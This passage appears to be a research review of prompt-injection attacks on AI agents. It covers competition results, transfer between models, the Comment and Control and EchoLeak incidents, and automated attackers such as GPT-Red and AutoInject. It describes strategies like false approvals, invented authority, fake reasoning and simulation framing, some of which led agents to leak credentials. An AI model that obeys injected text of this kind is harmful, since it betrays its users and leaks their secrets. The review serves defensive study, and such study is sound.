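The AgentBeats Security Arena, a spring 2026 competition, covered a much wider range of jobs. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports that teams submitted attacking and defending programs that all ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025. The teams developed their programs on 10 public scenarios, and the organisers then scored them on 21 scenarios the teams had not seen. Defenders in these unseen scenarios included an expense clerk, a conference reviewer and a smart-home controller. Each returned a structured decision for a program to check, which is simpler than the tool loop of a full agent.

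Attackers had 15 rounds per battle and could read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues chose this setup to represent an attacker who keeps opening new sessions, and they warn that the success rates are not predictions for agents in real use.

*Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a post by the organisers for Lambda, the cloud company where they work, sorts 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups. Four of the groups each won in several scenarios. Together, these four contained 664 attacks (46%) and covered 14 of the 21 scenarios. Attacks in one of the four falsely claimed that someone had already approved the request, and they worked against both the expense clerk and an agent that reorders industrial supplies. Each of the other six groups was concentrated in a single scenario.

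These counts include only winning attacks, so they don't show how often false approvals failed. Every attacking program faced all 21 scenarios, and one that favoured false approvals would have tried them everywhere. The analysis shows that one approach can win in unrelated jobs, but not that it wins more often than others or that an attacker could copy a winning text from one job to the next.

Apart from claims of authority, another 222 winning attacks were under about 100 characters long, and these won in 17 scenarios. Many were ordinary-sounding questions with a plausible excuse. A small change in wording could also decide whether an attack worked. Roughly 9% of the winning attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, in some cases with only one word changed, though some of those pairs may be due to luck.

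Jain and colleagues also ran the held-out scenarios on stronger models. Against one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, similar attacks succeeded at different rates depending on the scenario. Attackers who invented an official decision got the conference reviewer to accept a paper it should have rejected in 26 of 60 battles. Attackers got a merchant in a game to give away its goods in 9 of 15 battles by inventing a directive from the game's managers. In the smart-home scenario, where some attackers also cited invented policies or permissions, the controller unlocked a door in only 1 of 60 battles.

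The smart-home controller had a rule to refuse security-critical actions by default, and it could list an action as pending instead of carrying it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed unlocking requests as pending. A false claim of authority may therefore influence a model in many environments but do harm only in those that let the model act on it immediately. Jain and colleagues are cautious about using three scenarios to explain differences between models, and treat only the shared approach as well established.

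In the larger 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues likewise found one template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios.

### Incidents in commercial agents

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed a set of attacks called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek, Guan confirmed the attacks on three products that work with code on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In each case an outsider could make the agent reveal credentials by writing text on GitHub that the agent would read.

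Guan used the same general pattern against all three products but had to adapt it to each. He put the planted text in the title of a proposed code change for Claude Code, a comment for Gemini, and a hidden part of an issue report for Copilot. The attacks also sent out the stolen credentials by different routes. Digital Today notes that the first two attacks started automatically, while the third required a person to assign the issue to Copilot. According to Cyber Security News, Guan received a bounty for each of the three, although GitHub at first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue.

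Guan thinks the pattern applies to any agent that reads untrusted text from GitHub and can run tools in the same place as production secrets. That explanation is more about how companies build their products than how models read. The three products use different models, so we can't tell from this case whether the weakness is in the software or is one that the models share.

EchoLeak, disclosed in June 2025, worked similarly in a different kind of product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sent a Copilot user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked an unrelated question, the software retrieved the email, and Copilot followed the instructions and leaked confidential data. As in the GitHub cases, an outsider could write something the agent would read, and the agent had access to secrets and a way to send them out. Lambda uses the case to argue that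 companies should test types of attack across all their agents, as well as testing each agent in its own field.

### What an attacker has to fit to the target

The AgentBeats teams built their attack programs on 10 scenarios and then had to use them on 21 unfamiliar ones, so the change in their rankings gives some idea of what failed to carry over. Jain and colleagues found that attackers with fixed lists of scenarios or techniques tended to fall in the rankings, and one dropped from 5th place to 20th. Programs that chose their next move based on the defender's replies tended to hold steady or rise, and one went from 18th to 5th.

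Jain and colleagues arrived at this explanation by examining the programs after seeing the results, and some cases don't fit it well. The second-place team sorted scenarios into types, much as some of the teams that fell in the rankings did, but it stayed second. It may have relied less on the public scenarios because it had a broad pool of strategies.

They tested the value of feedback more directly with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three scenarios where attacks often succeeded. Attackers who could read the defender's replies won 18 of 60 battles, while those who couldn't won none of 36, despite making 15 attempts per battle. The sample is small, and the attackers without feedback started afresh from the same instructions every round, so they may also have tried less varied attacks.

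One battle in the competition shows how feedback helps an attacker. The attacker wanted a paper accepted, and both a polite appeal and a bare order failed. The tenth round succeeded with an order that gave a plausible reason and claimed to come from a body with the power to accept papers. An attacker can reuse a claim of authority in a new environment but has to choose an authority that makes sense there, since an expense clerk has no reason to follow orders from a review committee.

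An attacker can sometimes look up the more technical details, such as the names of tools and the format of the input. When Xie and colleagues withheld the coding agents' internal prompts from their automated search, the attacks' average success rate fell from 70% to 20%. It fell from 93% to 6% in the simulated Cursor, but only from 71% to 61% in Cline. When they supplied related prompts from a public collection, which did not exactly match the ones in use, the average was 71%, about the same as with the real prompts.

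An attack's way of claiming authority therefore seems to work fairly well across environments, but the tool names, the format and whatever makes the request plausible have to suit each target. An approximate match can be enough, so keeping a system prompt secret gives little protection if an old version is already public. When many deployments use the same agent software, an attacker who learns these details for one would have most of them for the others.

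## Does an attack that works on one model work on others?

An attack that works on one model often works on others, but the odds depend heavily on which model it first worked on and which the attacker tries next. Most of the evidence comes from two public competitions hosted by Gray Swan, a security company that pays people to attack AI agents on its website. In both, the organisers took attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the others.

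### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Each of its 44 scenarios gave an agent a job, a set of tools and some rules. An agent acting as a medical clerk, for instance, had to keep each patient's records from other patients. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make the agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario.

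Some participants attacked directly through the chat, while others attacked indirectly by planting text in content the agent would read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27% of sessions, compared with 6% for direct attacks. The transfer results combine both kinds, so they partly reflect direct attacks, some of which are close to jailbreaks.

Zou and colleagues measured transfer by applying attacks made for one model to each of the others. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou (2025) put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred best, with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the best sources. Less robust models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks made for almost any other model.

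The organisers warn that adding o3 late may have inflated its attack success rate. By then, participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and they may have reused some of them on o3.

Transfer was also high between models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This may mean that related models share weaknesses, but raw transfer rates also rise when the target is vulnerable to attacks in general.

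The organisers then built a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so no participant could have tailored an attack to them.

Zou and colleagues say that most attacks were closely fitted to one model and one scenario, but a few were much more general. One template had fixed wording with a slot for the attacker's goal. The figures below are the share of scenarios in which this template made each model break its rules. All five models had been superseded by the end of 2025.

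| Model | Scenarios where the template worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% |
| Command-R (Cohere) | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 33% |

The three Gemini models have the highest figures, as we would expect if Google's models had a weakness in common. However, we can't tell from one template whether they share a particular weakness or are just easier to attack in general.

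Some attacks may have worked on several models because the automatic judge wrongly counted them as successes. In one scenario, the agent's rules forbade it to write in French. A participant got it to repeat a French word that closely resembles its English equivalent a hundred times, and the judge counted this as a success. This trick should work on almost any model that will repeat a word. The organisers used a stricter judge to choose attacks for the benchmark, which probably removed some of these cases.

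### The 2026 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition is better evidence on prompt injection in agents because every attack was indirect. In nearly every scenario, the agent also had to carry out the harmful action without revealing it to the user. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts over three weeks, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen.

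The 13 models came from nine developers, and the organisers turned off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models. The website hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of aliases, so nobody could choose a target by reputation.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

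These models are from 2025, and some newer ones are considerably more robust. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures showing that, by July 2026, 2.0% of attackers given 15 attempts each succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The patterns of transfer may hold for longer than the scores do.

For the transfer experiment, the organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 competition models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning, but they didn't run the computer-use attacks on models that can't process images.

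The most vulnerable targets were Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, where 53% of the attacks worked, and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, where 51% did. The success rate was 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

Even that 2.5% overstates how well other models' attacks worked on Opus, because the organisers included each model's own attacks (those that had already worked on it) in its total. The figure corresponds to about 67 successes. At least half of Opus's own 44 attacks worked again, which accounts for at least 22 of the 67. So at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks from other models worked on Opus, or 1.7%.

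The source of the attack mattered as much as the target:

| Source model | Attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

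Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time, while none of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The second result is less surprising, and mostly reflects how robust Opus is. Very few attacks that had beaten other models worked on Opus, so at the typical rate, no more than about five of the 276 would have succeeded.

Transfer in the other direction, from Opus to Gemini 3 Pro, is harder to explain by the target's overall vulnerability alone. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of all the attacks, but to at least 44% of those that had worked on Opus. With only 44 attacks, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 12 to 15 points, and more if several of the attacks were variants by the same person. The gap is still too large to be sampling error.

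With a 44% to 81% chance of success on each of the other 14 models, an average Opus attack would beat between 6 and 11 of them. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post for Gray Swan by Dziemian (2026), concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything", which goes too far for a single attack. An attacker with several different attacks would do better. If three attacks each had a 44% chance against a model and succeeded independently, there would be an 82% chance that at least one worked.

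Developers can learn a lot by testing a weak model on attacks that have beaten stronger ones, but they learn little when one of the most robust models withstands attacks that people found on weaker models.

The same experiment gives weaker evidence that a particular attack does *not* transfer. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL because none of them had worked on any closed model. But the organisers tried each attack only once per model. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of the ten closed models would fail on all of them about 60% of the time, so some of the 95 may well work occasionally on closed models.

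### Robust models are not always the most capable

A model's score on ordinary benchmarks may not reliably predict how vulnerable it is to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how often attacks succeeded against a model and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. With 13 models, its magnitude would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

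The organisers think that a developer's training methods affect a model's resistance to attacks more than its capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were harder to attack, with success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

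Zou and colleagues found much the same in 2025. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed considerably in robustness. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models in over 41,000 attacked runs, also concludes that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust.

### Universal templates

Transfer is most obvious when nearly the same text works on many models. To find such texts, Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They linked attacks whose lists were very similar and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios.

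| General idea of the template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is inside a simulation with its own controls | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| A formal document replaces the agent's usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| A prominently formatted set of rules takes priority | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| The agent has been assigned a new ethical mode | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless material comes first, then the instructions | 19 | 3 | 9 |

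The largest group covered more than half of the scenarios with only small changes in wording. Because the models came from different developers, the organisers suspect a weakness in something language models have in common, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, says more cautiously that the templates "potentially" exploit shared weaknesses.

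All 63 attacks in that group came from one participant, so they were not 63 independent discoveries of the same weakness. The groups also contain only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the same template failed.

Universal templates account for little of the transfer in the competition. Even if all 117 attacks in the five groups were in the transfer experiment, they would make up less than 5% of its 2,679 attacks. Most of the attacks that transferred must have had more individual wording.

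The organisers also looked for broader similarities by using language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, such as planting fake reasoning for the agent to continue or claiming that something is urgent. The average attempt used about four. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, was among the three most successful for more than one of the three types of agent. The small overlap is understandable, since an attack has to suit the agent's task.

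The results were more consistent across model families. Fake reasoning was among the top three strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models. Which strategies work may therefore depend more on what the agent is doing than on who made the model.

That comparison is tentative because most of the strategies had very similar success rates. The best succeeded 4.3% of the time, and more than 20 succeeded at least 3% of the time. A few prolific participants with favourite strategies could easily change the order. The order also changed in the transfer experiment, where fake reasoning worked 27% of the time and three other strategies, including imitating the markers that separate parts of the agent's input, worked about 30%. The organisers suggest that fake reasoning transfers less well because the expected reasoning format differs between models.

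### Do attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses?

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that work on robust models transfer well because they exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler strategies that stronger models have learned to resist. The transfer matrix alone can't establish that these are two different kinds of weakness.

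A robust model also filters attacks. Suppose participants make the same 10,000 attempts on two models, and 100 are strong while the rest are ordinary.

| | Successes among 100 strong attacks | Successes among 9,900 ordinary attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 50 | 0 | 50 (0.5%) |
| Vulnerable model | 70 | 792 | 862 (8.6%) |

These hypothetical success rates are close to those of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 50 attacks that beat the robust model are strong, so about 70% of them will also beat the vulnerable one. Only 70 of the 862 attacks that beat the vulnerable model are strong, and half of those will beat the robust one, so the transfer rate in that direction is 4%.

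This reproduces the one-way pattern whatever makes an attack strong, whether that is a more believable excuse, clearer writing or a better fit with the user's task. Both models could have the same weakness, with the robust one needing a stronger attack to expose it.

The reruns suggest that the attacks that succeeded on Opus were strong and not just lucky. About 0.5% of all attempts on Opus succeeded, but the successful ones worked again at least half the time.

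To test whether attacks differ only in strength, researchers could take one set that had beaten Opus and another that had beaten Qwen3 VL, match them for strength by choosing attacks from each that work equally often on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then try both sets on GPT-5. If strength is the only difference, the two sets should do equally well on GPT-5. If the Opus set does better, it probably exploits something that robust models share and that strength on Gemini doesn't measure. The test would require running each attack many times.

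There are some signs that a single scale of strength is too simple. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to beat in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier were more vulnerable in the transfer experiment. Participants may have found weaknesses in Gemini that attacks developed against other models didn't exploit. If so, models have some weaknesses of their own, but we still wouldn't know whether the weaknesses of robust models are deeper.

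#### Easier scenarios

The 13 scenarios in which participants beat Opus may also have been easy to attack on every model, whereas attacks on the more vulnerable models came from many more scenarios. The published matrix combines all the scenarios, so we can't use it to rule this out. A fair comparison would test whether Opus attacks still transfer better than Qwen attacks from the same scenarios. The organisers have the data to do this, but with 44 Opus attacks there would be only a few per scenario.

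#### Better attackers

Another possibility is that the most skilled participants spent more of their time on the robust models. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that models with more attackers were not clearly easier to beat. But the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill, and the 50 most active participants did most of the work. Skilled participants could still notice which model was hardest and concentrate on it, even though the models' names were hidden.

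Some evidence suggests that the attacker matters a lot. In early tests that Lambda describes, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, and the choice of attacker mattered about as much as the choice of defender. The same may be true of human attackers.

Comparing attacks by the same person would test whether differences in skill between participants explain the gap. If someone's attacks on Opus transfer better than their attacks on Qwen3 VL, those differences can't be the reason. Extra effort still could be, since even a skilled attacker may write a quick attack for an easy model and spend hours on a hard one.

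#### Copying between models

Copying, which the organisers acknowledge, could also produce the pattern if participants took attacks that had already worked on several vulnerable models and reused them on Opus. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose suddenly when widely transferable templates appeared, which suggests that reuse was common.

The results for Gemini 3 Pro limit how much this can explain, since nobody could adapt an attack to a model that wasn't in the competition. They don't rule it out, though, because a text that has already worked on five models is probably general and so has a good chance of working on a sixth. Gray Swan's records of who tried which attack, and when, could settle the question. The organisers could repeat the analysis using only attacks that participants tried on Opus first and, for each other model, attacks that they tried on that model first.

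Attacks from another contest rarely worked on later models. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) took 2,018 texts that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a contest to hijack an email assistant, and replayed them on newer open-weight models. They worked in 128 of 2,052 runs on gpt-oss-20b (6%) and in 117 of 1,537 on Qwen3-30B (8%). Russinovich calculates a transfer rate of 14% between the contest's own models. Reuse by participants could have raised the rate within the contest, but the newer models may also be more robust. The texts that worked on the newer models imitated the formatting that marks different roles in the agent's input, so at least some transfer seems to depend on a feature that models share.

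The one-way pattern can occur without skilled attackers or copying. In TRAP, Korgul and colleagues gave every model the same prepared injections, and those that succeeded against the most robust model were still roughly a subset of those that succeeded against the others. The filtering effect and differences between scenarios are therefore the simplest explanations for most of the pattern, though skill and copying may add to it. Robust models may also share deeper weaknesses, but nobody has yet published a comparison of attacks matched for strength and scenario that would reveal them.

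## Do automatically generated attacks generalize as well as those people write?

Some do, depending on how they are generated. Meaningless strings found by swapping tokens have mostly failed on models outside the family they were made on. Readable injections written by another language model generalize better to new tasks, and programs that write new text for each case have worked against many models they hadn't been used on before. Nobody has yet published a comparison of human and automated attacks made on the same source model with similar effort, so the two can only be compared across separate experiments.

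Token-level search starts with a string of tokens and keeps the replacements that make the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The resulting string usually looks like random text. The best-known version, GCG, comes from jailbreak research and uses the model's internals to choose which replacements to try.

Rewriting uses a second language model, which writes an injection in ordinary language and revises it after each response from the target. With reinforcement learning, researchers also train the attacking model on the results of many attempts, so that it writes more injections like those that worked.

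### Token search and rewriting on the same tasks

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, David Hofer and colleagues compared gradient-based token search with rewriting on 80 AgentDojo task pairs, 20 from each environment. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from 2025, rewriting succeeded 45.2% of the time and gradient search 24.1%, although only gradient search could use the model's internals. Those figures are for universal attacks, which wrap the same text around any attacker goal. Attacks made for a single task pair did no better, at 44.6% and 23.0%.

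Access to the gradients seems to have made little difference. In two of the environments, a search that picked replacements at random succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for the search that used gradients. The main contrast is therefore between attacks made of noise and attacks made of readable text.

To test whether the universal attacks generalize to new tasks, the researchers made them using 18 task pairs from three environments and held out the travel environment. On Qwen3-4B, the rewritten attacks worked almost as well in the travel environment as on the tasks they were made for, while the gradient attacks lost more of their effect.

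GPT-5, also from 2025, was much harder to attack. Universal attacks that the rewriting program made specifically for GPT-5 succeeded only 4.7% of the time. They still worked on new task combinations in the three familiar environments but never in the travel environment, which Hofer and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Overfitting may be the cause, but the travel tasks were also hard to attack in general. Even on Qwen3-4B, a plain instruction almost never worked there, while it worked about 25% of the time in Slack. The lack of any successes in the travel environment is also weak evidence of overfitting because the test used only four universal texts and the overall success rate was so low.

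Writing attacks that generalize also seems to take more skill than writing attacks for a single task pair. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for single-pair attacks, but from 45.2% to 10.7% for universal attacks.

#### From a small open model to other models

The researchers then tested gradient-generated attack texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven other models without changing them, using 20 task pairs. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. All the models date from 2025.

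| Target | Texts made for one task pair | Universal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2 | under 2 |

The texts kept much of their effect within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it outside. The results within the family may still overstate how well the noise itself transfers, because each text also contains the attacker's goal in plain words. A plain instruction with no noise worked about 11% of the time on Qwen3-4B across the full set of tasks.

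Hofer and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised on small open models do not transfer to frontier models. However, they tested this only with texts made using gradients, so we don't know how well the rewritten ones would have transferred. Their reading of the successful injections suggests that many would have failed on GPT-5. Qwen3-4B often obeyed text that claimed authority and told it to drop its task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders, and the injections that succeeded against it looked like content the agent needed for the user's task.

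In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that people wrote against the much larger Qwen3 VL also rarely worked on the most robust models. But they worked at least 25% of the time on the more vulnerable models, while the highest success rate for gradient-made texts outside the Qwen family was 7.7%. This only suggests that human attacks transfer better, because the source models and tasks were different.

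*Neural Exec* (2024) has a more direct comparison, on open models that are now old. An attack that the search built from scratch worked very well on its source model but did worse than the best handwritten attack on two of three other models. When the search started from a handwritten attack instead, the resulting attack was slightly less effective on the source model than the one built from scratch, but far better than the handwritten attacks on the other models. Readable structure seems to have helped the attack transfer, and the search then improved the attack further.

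*Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), however, reports that texts optimised on a substitute model, without querying the target, transferred well across models and tasks. These were direct injections, so the result may not apply to agents that read outside content.

### A nonsense ending that worked on several models

The most interesting evidence that text that means nothing to a human reader can transfer comes from AutoInject, a reinforcement learning system. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used it to train a small language model to write short endings for a readable injection. Some of the endings were strings of unrelated words, yet similar ones kept appearing.

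The researchers tried the five most common of these endings, unchanged, on all 949 AgentDojo cases. The table shows how many cases the most effective ending succeeded in on five of the six models tested. For comparison, it includes approximate results for two of AgentDojo's handwritten attacks with no added ending: a plain instruction, and a longer message written to look as if it came from the user.

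| Model | Injection with nonsense ending | Plain instruction alone | Longer message alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 5 | 224 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 30 | 217 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46 | 38 | 192 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 5 | 76 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2 | 15 | 11 |

The paper is inconsistent about which readable text came before the ending, so it is unclear how much the ending helped, if at all. The main text describes the plain instruction, but the appendix shows the longer message. If it was the plain instruction, the ending helped greatly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly on GPT-4.1-nano, and not at all on GPT-5-nano. If it was the longer message, the ending made the attack less effective on every model in the table.

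Chen and colleagues suggest that the words may exploit patterns in models' training text, much as some attacks on image classifiers exploit patterns people can't see. They also say the words may come from examples in the attacking model's own instructions. If so, the words' repeated appearance doesn't show that training kept rediscovering the same weakness.

A fixed ending was also far less effective than the system that produced it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases when it could write and test new endings for each one, while the best nonsense ending succeeded in 7%.

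In another test, the researchers made endings in AgentDojo's bank environment with GPT-5-nano as the target, then reused them on eight cases from all four environments. The endings succeeded 10% of the time on GPT-5-nano itself, 48% on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both other models are easier to attack than GPT-5-nano, and eight cases is a very small sample. In a similar test on 16 bank tasks, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 1.7%.

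Writing new text for each case doesn't guarantee that an attack will generalize. In the same eight cases, RL-Hammer, an older trained attacker, wrote a new injection each time but did worse than AutoInject's fixed endings on all four new models. It did better on GPT-5-nano, which it had trained on, but only because of the two bank cases, which were similar to its training tasks.

### When the attacker transfers but its texts do not

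An attacker can succeed on many models that share few weaknesses by trying different tricks. Suppose there are ten tricks and each model is vulnerable to exactly one of them, chosen at random. A text that works on one model then has a 10% chance of working on another, but an attacker that tries all ten tricks will succeed on every model.

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning and uses internally. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an early version against nine models, then tried the attacks it found against each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well, and the researchers conclude that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

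GPT-Red itself generalizes well to new scenarios. The researchers gave it scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which were not part of its training, and let it test its attacks on GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The comparison also covers only one model, so it doesn't measure whose attacks work better on other models.

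Replaying old attacks on a newer model, GPT-5.6, comes closer to that second comparison. None of the competition's human attacks worked, though a grader wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of GPT-Red's attacks, depending on the set, even though its developers had trained it on other GPT-Red attacks. The two collections involved different tasks, and the researchers had deliberately kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks for the test, so the difference may not mean that GPT-Red's attacks stay effective for longer than human ones.

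GPT-Red also developed an attack on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and the attack then worked on the live agent. OpenAI describes the simulation as a close match, so this was a much smaller step than moving to an unfamiliar product.

#### Reusing strategies on new models

PIMiner, a rewriting system, keeps written notes on strategies that have worked and uses them when attacking a new model. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) built up these notes on four models and then tested PIMiner on others. PIMiner had up to ten tries per case and received feedback after each one on whether the attack had worked. The table shows how often at least one try succeeded, on 21 cases from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and 30 from AgentDojo.

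| Target | In training? | Competition cases | AgentDojo cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 61.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The target's robustness seems to have mattered more than whether PIMiner had practised on it. PIMiner did better on two models it had not practised on than on Sonnet 4.5. Against Opus 4.5 it succeeded in only one case in each set, even though it had practised on two other Claude models.

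These figures don't show how much of PIMiner's success came from its notes, because it could also adapt to each new model as it went. A separate test better isolated the effect of the notes by giving them to a simpler rewriting program that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The program's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. PIMiner had not targeted either of those models while compiling the notes, so at least some of the strategies were useful beyond the models they came from.

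The paper also reports that PIMiner's first try against Sonnet 4.5 worked 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for people's attempts in the competition. But PIMiner had already practised on Sonnet, while the figure for people includes all their early experiments.

#### An attacker that cannot see its target

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) published the strongest evidence of transfer to recent models in *Climbing the Hill*. They used reinforcement learning to train small attacking models against a series of increasingly robust targets. All the training tasks came from the GitHub part of AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases that also covers shopping and daily life. They then stopped training one attacker, whose last target was GPT-5.6-Terra, and tested it on six models it had not been trained against. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of ten injections worked.

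| Target | GitHub | Daily life | Shopping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (in training) | 58.3 | 45.0 | 31.7 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.4 | 97.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 80.0 | 97.5 | 82.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 80.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 | 47.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 46.7 | 35.5 | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9 | 20.5 | 2.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.8 |

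Before training, the attacker had failed completely against five of the six new models and succeeded in only 0.2% of cases against the other, Muse Spark, so what it learned from its training targets must have helped against the new ones. A change of task could still greatly reduce its success, as happened outside the GitHub tasks with some models, such as GPT-6-Luna.

The attacker also succeeded in 29.9% of AgentDojo cases against GPT-5.6-Terra, with success rates from 18% in the office workspace to 91% in Slack. A related attacker succeeded in 72.5% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna. Both attackers had trained against these models, so the researchers did not test either one on a new benchmark and a new model at the same time.

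Unlike GPT-Red and PIMiner, this attacker couldn't adapt to its target. It was given the user's task, the attack's goal and where the text would appear, but not the target model's identity or replies. If it had learned only tricks specific to its training targets, its attacks should have failed on other models. Their success suggests that models from several developers are vulnerable to the same general kind of text.

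This result doesn't show that the models are vulnerable to the same individual injections, since different ones among the ten may have worked on different models. Running the same ten on every model and comparing the overlap in successful injections with the overlap expected by chance would help settle this, but Yin and colleagues don't report such a test.

The kind of text that worked depended on the target, much as Hofer and colleagues had found. In the example Yin and colleagues examine, an attacker trained on the weak GPT-4o-mini told the agent to abandon the user's task, while attackers trained on stronger models made their goal look like part of that task. An attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra. As with human-written attacks, success against a weak model does little to predict success against a robust one.

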